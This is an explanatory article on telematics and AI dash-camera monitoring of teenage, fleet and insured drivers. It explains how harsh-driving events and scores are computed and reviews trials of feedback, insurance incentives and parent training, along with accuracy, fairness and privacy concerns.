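# Machine-learning monitoring of teenage and fleet drivers: safety, accuracy and consent

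## How vehicles and dash cameras turn driving into a score

Driver monitoring uses sensors in a vehicle or phone to record how a person drives and reports the result to someone else, usually a parent, an employer or an insurer. It relies on telematics, the recording and transmission of data about a vehicle's location, speed and movement. Software searches the data for risky driving events, moments when a measurement crosses a threshold, and combines them into a driving score. Many systems add an AI dash camera, which is mounted on the windscreen and uses software to classify behaviour, such as phone use, from video. Driver monitoring is widespread. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of harsh driving in Milan, drew on more than 4.2 million vehicles that carry one Italian insurance group's recording boxes.

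Road crashes killed 40,990 people in the United States in 2023, according to the federal count cited in *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Monitoring concentrates on new drivers and people who drive for work. Teenagers crash most often just after they begin to drive alone. They are three times as likely as adults to be in a fatal crash, and their crashes fall by 40% after 18 months of driving, according to *HazAPP*, the protocol for a trial of parents' driving lessons. With working drivers, the employer's costs matter as much as the danger. *Video-Based Vehicle Safety Systems* (Gray, Washington and colleagues, 2024), which a privacy non-profit wrote with a camera vendor, lists litigation and insurance costs among the reasons fleets install cameras. It adds that fleet drivers typically cannot choose their vehicle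 or its safety features, and often depend on unions to bargain over them.

The technology began with the crash recorders that carmakers fitted alongside airbags in the 1990s. These keep a few seconds of data from around a collision. Event-triggered video extended recording to driving that did not end in a crash. *An Exploration of Vehicle-Based Monitoring of Novice Teen Drivers* (Lerner, Jenness and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2007 study in rural Iowa in which a hard stop or swerve lit a lamp in the teenager's car and saved a video clip. The clips were downloaded in the school car park, staff removed the false alarms by hand, and each family received a CD-ROM every week. Meanwhile, insurers began to offer dongles that plug into a car's diagnostic port and record mileage and braking.

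Phone apps then removed the need for separate hardware, since a phone already contains an accelerometer and a GPS receiver. AI cameras came last. Samsara, an American company that sells cameras and trackers to fleets, first used AI only to look for distraction in clips that a harsh event had already triggered. By July 2020, according to Samsara (2020), its cameras could detect tailgating themselves and upload the footage, so a driver could generate an event even when the vehicle was moving normally.

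### From sensor to event

Suppose a delivery van driver brakes hard for a pedestrian and, ten minutes later, picks up a phone. The van has a box containing an accelerometer and a GPS receiver, and a camera with one lens facing the road and the other facing the driver.

The accelerometer measures acceleration in units of g (9.8 metres per second squared), and braking gives negative values. The box must first work out which way is forward, and it detects harsh events only after this calibration, which can take a few hours in Samsara's product. It then detects hard braking by comparing each reading with a threshold. In a trial with ticketed teenagers in Ohio, reported in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted any reading at or below −0.45g as hard braking. A vehicle braking at −0.45g loses about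 10 mph every second and would stop from 30 mph in about three seconds and 20 metres.

There is no agreed threshold for hard braking. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* defined it as anything above 0.3g. GPS Insight's *Defining Thresholds for Your Fleet* recommends 0.38g for the lightest vehicles and 0.29g for trucks of 16,001 to 19,500 pounds. One Samsara definition is a loss of at least 16 mph in two seconds or less, an average of roughly 0.36g or more. A stop at 0.40g would count against a Tesla driver but go unrecorded for a teenager in Ohio. Samsara also warns that a pothole or a kick to the device can register as a crash.

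Phone use is harder to detect because no single measurement corresponds to it. To detect it, the camera's software uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers run labelled images through the network and adjust the values until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, it returns an estimate for each learned category: eyes on the road, head down, phone in hand.

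Yang, Ridgeway and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring*, review how driver-monitoring systems infer where a driver is looking. One older method located 56 landmarks on the face and used them to assign the gaze to one of six regions, such as the road or the rear-view mirror. It was right 91.4% of the time on images of 50 people. A later network worked directly from the upper half of the face, without landmarks, and reached about 95%, though with only 11 drivers. Another team reached about 80% with people in various eyeglasses and in difficult light. Sunglasses, hats, a hand across the face, sudden changes of light and vibration degrade the image. These figures measure accuracy per image in research datasets, not the share of a fleet's alerts that will be right.

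Head pose alone can mislead. Samsara's distraction detector looks for a dip of the head, so it may miss a driver who holds a phone at eye level, and the company has a separate category for phone use. Drowsiness is even harder to judge from one sign. Samsara argues that neither yawning nor prolonged eye closure is sufficient evidence by itself. In the sales presentation *AI that keeps the world running*, Ramos (2025) contrasted older products, which apply a threshold to one sign such as closed eyes, with a model that learns from examples of fatigue. The technical distinction is real, although here a vendor is describing its rivals.

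Even the learned detectors use fixed thresholds. By default, Samsara reports inattention only above 25 mph and after nine seconds, during which a vehicle at 60 mph travels nearly 800 feet. Its tailgating detector uses the camera to estimate the gap to the vehicle ahead, then applies cut-offs of a 0.7-second gap held for 30 seconds at 45 mph or more.

Detecting hard braking, acceleration, cornering and speeding generally requires no machine learning. Motive's *Harsh Driving*, a help page from a rival fleet-camera company, credits "advanced hardware and AI", but the trigger it describes is a g-force threshold that varies with the behaviour and the type of vehicle. Motive's *Smart Event Thresholds* describes a method between simple thresholds and machine learning, with default limits that draw on data from hundreds of thousands of vehicles and take account of location. For speeding, the Ohio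 researchers compared the vehicle's speed with posted limits from online maps, so errors in the maps would produce incorrect events.

### From event to score

When the system detects an event, it may or may not give an in-cab alert, which is a sound, voice or light that warns the driver. Samsara ships distraction detection with the audio alert switched off, so a fleet that keeps the default can receive a clip of a lapse even though the driver heard no alert.

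The system then uploads the evidence. Samsara's system sends ten seconds of video for harsh driving, five for distraction, two for phone use and a still image for a missing seat belt, along with the time, a map of the trip and the peak g-force. Fleets can pay Samsara to have its staff check events within 24 hours, but phone-use and crash events go straight to the fleet's inbox without that check.

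Roy and colleagues criticise telematics scores for penalising hard braking whether or not the driver was stopping for a pedestrian. Vendors provide a remedy, but someone has to watch the clip and apply it. A manager using Motive can dismiss an unavoidable event within four weeks, and a "defensive driving" label in Samsara's system replaces the penalty with a credit.

The remaining events go into the score. Samsara starts at 100 and, for most behaviours, subtracts a weight multiplied by the number of events per 1,000 miles. For speeding, it uses the share of driving time spent speeding. The default weights come from Samsara's benchmark data on its customers' fleets, and each fleet can change them. Motive's *Safety Score* also uses events per 1,000 miles, over a rolling four weeks, but converts the rates to points with a table. The score never goes below 50, which Motive says is meant to keep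 drivers motivated.

An invented example shows how much a score depends on the settings. Driver A has 8 hard brakes and 2 phone events in 2,000 miles, or 4 hard brakes and 1 phone event per 1,000 miles. Driver B has 2 hard brakes and 3 phone events in 1,000 miles. The first row below uses Samsara's subtraction with two of Motive's default weights for a dual-facing camera, 4 for a hard brake and 10 for a phone event.

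| Setting | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard brake 4, phone 10 | 100 − (16 + 10) = 74 | 100 − (8 + 30) = 62 |
| Phone weight cut to 3 | 100 − (16 + 3) = 81 | 100 − (8 + 9) = 83 |
| Original weights, braking threshold moved from −0.45g to −0.40g | 100 − (32 + 10) = 58 | 100 − (8 + 30) = 62 |
| Road-facing camera only: hard brake 6, phone use not scored | 100 − 24 = 76 | 100 − 12 = 88 |

In the third row, the looser threshold counts eight more of A's stops and none of B's. B's score overtakes A's in each of the last three rows, although neither has driven any differently. The fourth row uses Motive's default braking weight for fleets without a driver-facing camera, whose scores leave out phone use. Because mileage also affects the score, one more phone event under the original weights would take 10 points off B's score but only 5 off A's.

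Counting events also ignores their severity, so a stop at −0.46g and one at −0.90g each add one to the tally. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) tries to fix this by scoring severity as well as frequency. Tesla's *Safety Score* instead estimates collisions per million miles, with each factor multiplying the estimate. One extra unit on its hard-braking measure raises the estimate by about 26%.

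The score then goes to whoever arranged the monitoring. In the Ohio trial, teenagers who received feedback got a report every two weeks comparing their score with other participants', and some of their parents could see it too. Employers see rankings and clips on a dashboard and use them for coaching, in which a supervisor later reviews recorded events with the driver. Some also tie bonuses to the score, and Motive lets each company decide what score qualifies. Samsara advises never basing hiring, dismissal or pay decisions on the score alone. Insurers can use similar data for usage-based insurance, which prices a policy partly on recorded mileage or behaviour.

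### Measuring error, and three questions to keep apart

Four terms describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real instances of a behaviour that the system flags. Specificity is the share of moments without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and a false alert is one given when the behaviour did not occur. (Vendors also use "sensitivity" for a setting that lowers the threshold, which usually catches more real instances and produces more false alerts.)

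A detector can have high sensitivity and specificity but low precision, especially when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 short stretches of driving include phone use. A system with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. With 98% specificity, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 stretches without phone use. Only 90 of its 288 alerts are correct, a precision of 31%.

Precision also depends on what an alert is supposed to mean. Lerner and colleagues report a study of 42 newly licensed Virginia teenagers in which sensor triggers were meant to find crashes and near-crashes. Reviewers watched video of more than 3,000 triggers and validated about 12% overall and 20% of those for hard deceleration. The accelerometer may have measured every hard stop correctly, even though most weren't crashes or near-crashes.

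Even if a system detects a behaviour correctly, the resulting score may not predict crashes. The best-known evidence on prediction comes from the same Virginia teenagers. *Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes?* (Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) found that a month with more hard stops, fast starts and sharp turns tended to precede a month with a crash or near-crash. The model had an area under the curve of 0.76, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen risky month above a randomly chosen safe one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for assessing a group but rather weak for judging one person. The slides *Elevated G-Force Event Rate Analyses* (Simons-Morton, 2012) report a correlation with crashes and near-crashes of 0.71 for hard stops but only 0.25 for rapid starts.

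I would discount even the 0.71 somewhat.

Of the teenagers' 274 recorded outcomes, 238 were near-crashes, which the researchers defined as situations that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre. A hard stop is often such a manoeuvre, so hard stops and near-crashes overlap. The 0.76 model reduces this overlap by predicting a month ahead, but most of the outcomes it predicts are still near-crashes.

How often a driver brakes hard depends partly on the road. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on road segments in California and Virginia and found that segments with more hard braking tended to have more crashes. At one merge between two Californian freeways, the hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the state's freeway average. A careful driver who commutes through that merge may record hard-braking events that a careless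 driver on empty roads would not.

Testing whether monitoring changes driving requires a comparison group. In the Iowa study, the teenagers with the most events cut them by 72% in nine weeks, but the researchers did not track similar teenagers without the device, and new drivers improve anyway. In an Israeli fleet study that Lerner and colleagues also describe, crash rates fell by 38% among 191 monitored drivers and by 19% in the unmonitored rest of the fleet, so half of the apparent benefit might have come without the device. The device itself may not be what improves driving. In workplaces, according to the review by Yang and colleagues, monitoring most often reduces risky driving only when a supervisor coaches drivers or holds them to account.

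## Insurance discounts for monitored driving

Insurers offered ordinary motorists discounts for accepting monitoring years before AI cameras reached delivery fleets. One in four American drivers now opts in to usage-based insurance, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), and the digital-rights group EFF reports that all of the top ten insurers run voluntary programmes. Insurers know which customers later make claims, so they can check driving scores against real losses.

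*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how these programmes usually work. The customer enrols and, in most programmes, installs a phone app. The insurer records driving for three to six months, shows the customer scores and tips, and then quotes a price for the next policy. Most customers get a discount, but very risky drivers may pay more. Terms vary, and the Safeco programme in Actuarial Review's *Bumps in the Telematics Road* lasted 90 days and could lower the price but not raise it. Many insurers advertise savings of up to 30% or 40%, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance*.

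Average savings can be much lower. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses the records of a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars. The insurer told them it would count high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how it would use these to set prices. Customers who agreed got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%. The device beeped at bad driving and collected 100 to 150 days of data. At renewal, the average monitored driver received a further 7% off, which continued at later renewals, though some drivers paid a surcharge. On the average six-month premium of $632, 7% is about $44.

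Only 10% to 20% of customers completed the programme. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, almost all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer showed them their projected discount. The insurer did not share the data or use it to handle claims.

### Careful drivers, or drivers taking care

Monitored customers may have fewer claims for two reasons. Careful drivers expect a good score, so they have more reason to enrol, which economists call selection. Drivers may also take more care once a discount depends on it. Jin and Vasserman call this the moral hazard effect, because insurance otherwise weakens a driver's incentive to avoid a crash.

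A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers combines the effect of monitoring with any existing differences between the two groups. In Jin and Vasserman's data, before any statistical adjustment, unmonitored drivers made about 45 liability claims per 1,000 drivers in their first six months, and monitored drivers made about 32. An insurer could truthfully advertise that its monitored customers had 29% fewer claims. But over the following year, with the devices gone, the rates were about 44 and 39 per six months. Most of the gap had closed, which suggests that the monitored drivers had been taking extra care. The remaining gap suggests that they were safer drivers to begin with.

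Jin and Vasserman used data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. To remove trends that affected all drivers, they measured how each monitored driver's claims changed when monitoring ended and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. After adjusting for the characteristics that the insurer used in pricing, they found that monitoring lowered claims by 9 per 1,000 drivers, or 23%. Because the average device was in place for only 142 days, they also estimated the reduction for a full six months of monitoring, which is their headline figure of 30%. More careful driving under monitoring explained 64% of the adjusted gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and selection (safer drivers choosing to be monitored) explained the rest.

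The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Jin and Vasserman checked this in later periods, when nobody had a device, and found that the trends did not diverge. They had no records from before the customers joined, so they inferred the benefit from the rise in claims after monitoring ended. The estimate applies only to people who volunteered. Drivers who refused may be less able to change how they drive, so a compulsory programme might achieve less. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched.

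### Paying drivers at random

Random assignment solves the selection problem, at least among people willing to join a study. *Pay-as-you-Drive Vehicle Insurance as a Tool to Reduce Crash Risk* (Bolderdijk and Steg, 2011) describes an experiment with customers under 30 from five Dutch insurers. The researchers wrote to about 6,000 policyholders, invited 228 to take part and ended with usable data on 141. A GPS device in each car logged position and speed every 100 metres.

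Drivers in the incentive group could earn up to €50 a month off their premium for four months: €30 for keeping to speed limits, €15 for driving less and €5 for avoiding weekend nights. A website showed them how much they could gain or lose. The control group had the same device but no feedback, and each member received €200 regardless of how they drove. The table shows the share of distance that each group drove at 6% or more above the speed limit, outside peak hours.

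| Group | Nov–Dec, before rewards | Jan–Feb, rewards | Mar–Apr, rewards | May–June, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | 18.6% | 17.7% | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| Control | 17.9% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Speeding fell by one percentage point in the incentive group from the first period to the third, but rose by 1.8 points in the control group. Better weather may explain some of that rise. Bolderdijk and Steg suspect that drivers in both groups had also slowed down when the device was new and gradually forgot about it. They therefore treat the final figure of 20.5% as the incentive group's normal level and estimate that the reward cut speeding by 14%, from 20.5% to 17.6%. Comparing the two groups' changes gives nearly the same reduction, 2.8 points.

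However, they convert this into hours incorrectly. They say a typical young driver would speed for 39 fewer hours a year, which is 14% of the 280 hours spent driving. A drop of 2.9 percentage points equals about eight hours.

The rewards for reducing mileage and weekend night driving had no detectable effect on either. They were smaller than the reward for speed, and the drivers interviewed afterwards said that these habits were very hard to change. Most of the incentive group never opened the website in the first two months of rewards, so the money probably mattered more than the feedback. The improvement ended when the payments stopped.

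Ebert and colleagues ran a much larger trial, for which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety paid. They recruited American drivers in early 2024 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that offered $150 for taking part. An app using the same scoring software as many insurers recorded everyone for six weeks without feedback. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for 12 weeks:

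- Observation (372 drivers): monitoring only, with no feedback and no reward for safe driving.
- Standard Feedback (369): a weekly text with scores for phone use, speeding, braking and acceleration, as in a typical insurance programme.
- Assigned Goal (356): a weekly text about the driver's lowest-scoring behaviour, with a target usually five points above the current score.
- Chosen Goal (352): the same idea, but the driver picked the behaviour and the target.

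Drivers in the three feedback groups could also earn up to $100 at the end, depending on their overall score. The advertisements did not mention this money, so that drivers in the Observation group would have less reason to quit. After the 12 weeks, the texts and the reward stopped, and the app kept recording for another six weeks. Each cell below gives a figure for the 12-week programme, then one for the six weeks after it, both adjusted for differences between the groups.

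| Measure | Observation | Standard Feedback | Assigned Goal | Chosen Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 100 | 76.2 / 76.2 | 78.8 / 78.9 | 79.4 / 79.4 | 79.4 / 79.2 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 / 2.4 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 / 9.2 | 7.8 / 7.5 | 8.2 / 7.9 | 7.7 / 8.0 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 / 11.8 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 9.7 / 10.4 |
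| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 / 3.7 | 3.8 / 4.0 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 4.0 |

During the programme, the feedback groups sped 11% to 13% less than the Observation group, braked hard 16% to 21% less and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less. They spent 12 to 18 fewer seconds speeding per hour of driving, which the app counted from 10 mph over the limit, and had about two fewer hard-braking events per 100 miles, counted from a fairly low threshold of 0.30g. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly. The researchers had designed the trial to detect five-point gaps in the overall score, so it could easily have missed a real half-point difference between them.

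Phone use did not improve, although it is arguably the most dangerous of the four behaviours. Ebert blames the app's default scoring, which gave the average driver 92.5 out of 100 for handling a phone during about 6% of driving time. He compares this to an "A" where a "C" would have been right. Drivers had little reason to work on phone use because it looked like their strongest area. Penn Medicine notes that earlier trials by many of the same researchers did reduce phone use when they concentrated on it and used weekly cash or a game with a leaderboard.

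Much of the improvement lasted through the final six weeks, when all three feedback groups still had higher overall scores than the Observation group and sped less. Only Assigned Goal still had significantly fewer hard brakes and rapid accelerations, though the averages in Standard Feedback had barely changed. In its summary, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety takes the lasting improvement as a sign that drivers had formed habits and cared about more than the money.

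That may be right, but six weeks is a short time, and the drivers were still being monitored and could earn $5 a week for keeping the app running on their phones. In Jin and Vasserman's study, claims rose once drivers no longer had the device. Continued monitoring cannot be the whole explanation, since the Dutch drivers went back to speeding while they still had their GPS devices. But they had seen little feedback, while the Americans had received texts and safety tips every week for three months. None of these studies combined regular feedback with money and then followed drivers for long after all monitoring had stopped.

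Much smaller rewards may also work, though the evidence is weaker. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* (Kontaxi, Sideris and colleagues, 2025) followed 86 users of a Greek insurance app. For three months the drivers received only feedback. In December 2024, a 23-day challenge offered €2 food-delivery coupons for a good speeding score. A second, 12-day challenge offered €5 off fuel for a good overall score. The study divided drivers into three groups by their earlier behaviour. The middle group reduced its speeding from 4.8% to 3.7%, and the high-risk group reduced the amount by which it exceeded limits from 6.4 km/h to 5.3 km/h.

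The study had no control group, and the 86 drivers were people who had taken part in both challenges, out of more than 320 who had registered. Drivers selected for unusually bad behaviour in one period also tend to look better in the next, even without intervention, because some were just having a bad few months. Two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes the app. The results justify a randomised trial of small rewards, but they can't show that a €2 coupon made anyone drive more slowly.

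### Whether a score predicts crashes

Ebert has projected that enrolling every American driver in such a programme could prevent 300,000 crashes a year, about 5% of the total. His trial measured scores and events, so the projection depends on how closely these track crashes.

The newly licensed Virginia teenagers had anywhere from almost no high-force events to about 50 per 100 miles. Simons-Morton and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.07 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.12) between a month's event rate and a crash or near-crash the next month, where 1 would mean no relationship. Fox News' *Risky starts and stops predict teen crashes* reports only 37 crashes in more than 68,000 trips, and Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* reports that 26 of the 42 teenagers had at least one. With so few crashes, the study could hardly predict which teenager would crash next.

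Jin and Vasserman had enough drivers to compare monitoring scores with insurance claims. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60% fewer claims than customers who had not enrolled, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. The score also added to what the insurer already knew. Among drivers with similar ages, vehicles, credit histories and records of accidents and violations, a score one standard deviation worse than average was associated with 29% more claims.

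This is good evidence that telematics can improve on age and driving record. It is less clear how much telematics adds once an insurer knows mileage. Jin and Vasserman do not list annual mileage among the main characteristics, and the insurer's score penalised high mileage. Some of the 29% may therefore reflect how far people drove, which an insurer could learn from an odometer.

Predicting claims across a million customers is also much easier than judging one customer's risk. The average driver in these data made about one liability claim every ten years. If claims arrive at random at a steady rate, 95% of average drivers will have none in a given six months, as will 90% of drivers who are twice as risky. Even after ten years, about 14% of the riskier drivers will have a clean record, while 26% of average drivers will have made two or more claims. Checking a score against a driver's own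 claims would therefore take at least ten years, by which time the driver would be older and probably driving another car.

An insurer can tolerate errors in individual drivers' scores because its prices need to be right only on average. A parent or employer who wants to know whether one person is dangerous has a harder problem. Even if a bad score means that a driver's expected claims are 29% above average, that driver still has about a 94% chance of having no claim in the next six months.

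Recent actuarial research tries to compensate for the scarcity of insurance claims. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (Zhang, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) predicts each driver's weekly near misses, using a year of data on 354 commercial drivers in Ireland who covered 8.1 million kilometres. Its model, which allows for many weeks without a near miss and fits separate equations to groups of similar drivers, outperformed simpler models.

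But these near misses are events that sensors flag, such as harsh braking, serious speeding and lane departure. A model that predicts next week's events well may or may not predict crashes. Some of the counts also look doubtful. The highest weekly total for harsh acceleration is 3,996 events, each above 6 metres per second squared, a rate that would take a vehicle from rest to 60 mph in about four and a half seconds. The fleet's largest engine was 2.3 litres, so a faulty sensor seems more likely than that many real events.

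The severity index in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* uses no insurance claims data. The researchers developed it with 40 trips by six drivers, who drove normally, aggressively or as if drowsy. One driver's trips show why severity might matter. With a single braking threshold, the normal trip had 41 readings beyond the limit and the drowsy trip had 31, so a simple count would rank the drowsy trip as safer. But ten of the drowsy readings were extreme, and none of the normal ones were. The index is a sensible improvement in measurement, but six people acting out driving styles cannot show how much it adds to age, driving record and mileage in predicting real losses. Jin and Vasserman's older data are more informative on that question than either of these newer studies.

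### Fairer prices, or new penalties

Conventional car insurance sets premiums by group, so a careful 20-year-old pays for the crashes of other 20-year-olds. Supporters of telematics argue that it can base premiums on how each person drives instead. ESSEC Metalab, a centre at a French business school, asks why a 25-year-old who never speeds should subsidise "an occasionally reckless 50-year-old". Prince (2026), in *Tel-AI-Matic Privacy*, also sees real potential for telematics to improve safety and limit discrimination in underwriting.

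Whether this happens depends on what insurers do with the older factors. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study still used age, credit history, postcode and other factors to set every customer's starting price, then adjusted monitored customers' prices using their driving scores. A careful young driver could earn a discount from a price that was still high because of age.

Scores can also penalise drivers for their circumstances. That insurer counted night driving, and the Dutch experiment paid drivers to avoid weekend nights. Night driving carries more risk, so the charge may be accurate, but a nurse on a late shift cannot avoid it by driving better. Hard braking raises a similar problem for city drivers, because it depends partly on traffic and road layout. Insurers often already charge more in densely populated areas, so unless they adjust for this, a city driver could pay twice for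 the same traffic.

Drivers in the AAA trial improved by similar amounts whatever their age, sex or race, and the foundation concludes that this lessens concerns about equity. Drivers who improve equally can still be charged different prices, though, because two people can each gain three points and remain 20 points apart if one of them works nights in a city. Two of the three kinds of feedback also worked less well for rural drivers, although there were only 186 of them and chance may explain the difference.

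Prince warns that driving data can also expose sensitive information about health and legally protected traits, and that insurers can feed ever more of it into AI systems that look for correlations with risk. For example, weekly trips to a dialysis clinic would be easy to spot in a location history. If such trips happen to correlate with claims, a model could raise the driver's premium without any record of the illness.

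EFF argues that insurers should collect only what they need to assess risk, which may not include location. Leaving out location would protect privacy but make some scores less accurate. An insurer needs to know which road a driver was on to tell whether they were speeding, and to avoid blaming them for a dangerous junction. Software on the phone could match the car's location to the road and send only the result, so the insurer would not have to keep a record of every trip.

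Drivers can avoid monitoring by declining to enrol, as long as they can afford the unmonitored price. From customers' choices in three states, Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver considered the lost privacy, effort and inconvenience of monitoring equivalent to a cost of $93. That is slightly more than a 7% discount on the average premium would save in a year, which helps to explain why so few enrolled. The insurer did not raise prices for those who refused, mainly because some state regulators resisted increases, but also because it had to compete with other insurers. Without those limits, drivers who refused monitoring to protect their privacy could pay more each year as safer drivers moved to the monitored group.

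## The Ohio trial of monitoring and parent training for ticketed teenagers

ProjectDRIVE, a randomised trial in Ohio, tested whether feedback and parent training reduced risky driving among 16- and 17-year-olds who had just received a traffic ticket. Yang and colleagues published the main results in April 2026. Feedback from a device in the car did not reduce risky driving events on its own. Teenagers whose parents also saw the reports and had training in how to discuss them had about a third fewer events than the control group.

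Teenagers with traffic tickets are an obvious group to target because so many offend again. *ProjectDRIVE*, the trial's published protocol (Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues, 2024), cites six-month re-offence rates as high as 56%. Parents also tend to become less involved during the risky first months when teenagers drive alone.

### Recruiting families in court

Ohio requires a driver under 18 who receives a ticket to appear in juvenile traffic court with a parent. Between September 2020 and June 2024, the researchers recruited families at six county courts. Staff described the study during the judge's opening remarks and stressed that it was voluntary. They met interested families only after the hearing, and judges did not know who had joined, so families had less reason to fear that refusing would affect their case. Parents gave written consent and teenagers assented. About 43% of the teenagers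 had speeding-related tickets, and the rest had tickets for offences such as failing to yield.

The trial used a small device made by the fleet-tracking company Azuga, which plugged into the car's diagnostic port under the steering wheel and worked with a phone app. It detected speeding, hard braking and sudden acceleration, and in some cars unfastened seat belts. It could not detect phone use, so the researchers surveyed the teenagers about that every two weeks. Cuyahoga County Juvenile Court's recruitment flyer, *ProjectDRIVE Study for Teens and Their Parents*, exaggerated when it said the device could "detect any unsafe driving behavior".

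The researchers randomly assigned 265 parent–teenager pairs to three groups and analysed 240 of them, 80 in each group:

- Control: the device recorded the teenager's driving, but nobody received feedback.
- Feedback only: the teenager received feedback, and the parent received neither reports nor training.
- Feedback plus parent training: the teenager received the same feedback, and the parent received both reports and training.

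The car beeped when the teenager braked at −0.45g or harder, accelerated at more than 0.35g or drove faster than 75 mph. Driving more than 10 mph over the posted limit triggered a phone notification only after the trip ended, so a teenager doing 50 mph in a 35 mph zone got no speed warning while driving. Teenagers could look up where and when each event had happened, and their fortnightly reports included suggestions for improvement.

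Parents in the third group had a 50-minute video call with a traffic safety specialist, who taught them motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Parents practised asking open questions, affirming what the teenager did well, and reflecting and summarising what they heard. *Factors Influencing Participation and Engagement in a Teen Safe Driving Intervention* (Rose, Sieck and colleagues, 2024) quotes one parent describing a more common first response: "You better knock it off or give me the keys". Parents also had an online guide with 26 short lessons, reminders every two weeks to look at the driving data, and a second session with the specialist after two months.

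The programme lasted three months, and the researchers recorded driving for another three months after it ended. Parents could earn up to $180 and teenagers up to $240 for completing surveys. Unlike the insurance trials, ProjectDRIVE offered no money for safer driving.

### Fewer events and shorter spells of speeding

The 240 teenagers made 160,095 trips, of which 78% had no risky events. The table shows the rates for all six months.

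| Events per 1,000 miles | Control | Feedback only | Feedback plus parent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 43.5 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| Sudden acceleration | 27.0 | 32.6 | 23.6 |
| More than 10 mph over the limit | 14.9 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| Above 75 mph | 15.9 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| All risky events | 101.3 | 106.3 | 77.7 |

The control group averaged about one event every ten miles. The parent-training group's rate was 23% lower, and about half of the difference came from less hard braking.

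Yang and colleagues then used a statistical model that adjusted for sex and age and allowed for differences between individual teenagers. Compared with the control group, the adjusted rate ratio was 0.98 for feedback only (97.5% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.31) and 0.68 for feedback plus parent training (0.51 to 0.90). The intervals are 97.5% rather than the usual 95% because the trial had two main outcomes, and so two chances of a false positive. The model's 32% reduction is larger than the 23% in the table, partly because raw rates give more weight to the teenagers who drove the most. A reasonable estimate of the reduction is between a quarter and a third.

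The parent-training group also had 31% fewer events than the feedback-only group (ratio 0.69, interval 0.51 to 0.92). This is the best evidence that involving parents helped, because teenagers in both groups heard the same beeps and received the same reports. The trial was too small to show which kinds of event became less frequent. Even for hard braking, the 95% interval for the comparison with the control group ran from 0.58 to 1.01, which includes 1 (no difference).

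The second main outcome was the share of miles that teenagers drove while speeding. Yang and colleagues report that this share was 36% lower than in the control group with feedback only (ratio 0.64, interval 0.54 to 0.79) and 46% lower with feedback plus parent training (0.54, interval 0.47 to 0.68). The difference between the two feedback groups could be due to chance.

These percentages are probably too high. They describe trips with at least some speeding, on which the control group spent about 50% of its miles speeding and the other groups about 40%, rounded to the nearest ten points. A 46% reduction from 50% would leave 27%, which does not round to 40%. The percentages are probably reductions in odds, because the researchers used beta regression, which normally compares odds. The odds here are the share of miles spent speeding divided by the share not spent speeding. A 36% reduction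 in the odds would lower the share from 50% to 39%, and a 46% reduction would lower it to 35%. Speeding would then have fallen by about 22% and 30%, which is still a useful improvement.

Feedback alone reduced the distance spent speeding but not the number of speeding events. This could happen if the system counts an event each time the car crosses the speed threshold. A teenager who reaches 80 mph on a motorway and stays there for eight miles would then have one event. A teenager who slows down at the beep after a mile, then later speeds for another mile, would have two events but only two miles of speeding. The results fit this pattern. The feedback-only group had slightly more events above 75 mph than the control group, but drove a smaller share of its miles above that speed.

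A beep cannot shorten a hard stop in the same way, because the stop is almost over when the beep sounds. To avoid the next one, the driver has to leave more space or notice a hazard earlier, which is harder than easing off the accelerator. The beep also cannot explain all the reduction in speeding, because it sounded only above 75 mph. Any improvement at lower speeds must have come from the notifications and reports that teenagers saw after driving.

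### Access to reports or better conversations

Parents in the third group received both information and training, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. According to the protocol, those parents could see the routes, locations and times of trips as well as the fortnightly reports. Teenagers might slow down because they know a parent can check their trips, regardless of how well the parent talks to them about driving. The researchers would have needed a fourth group, whose parents received reports but no training, to separate the two explanations.

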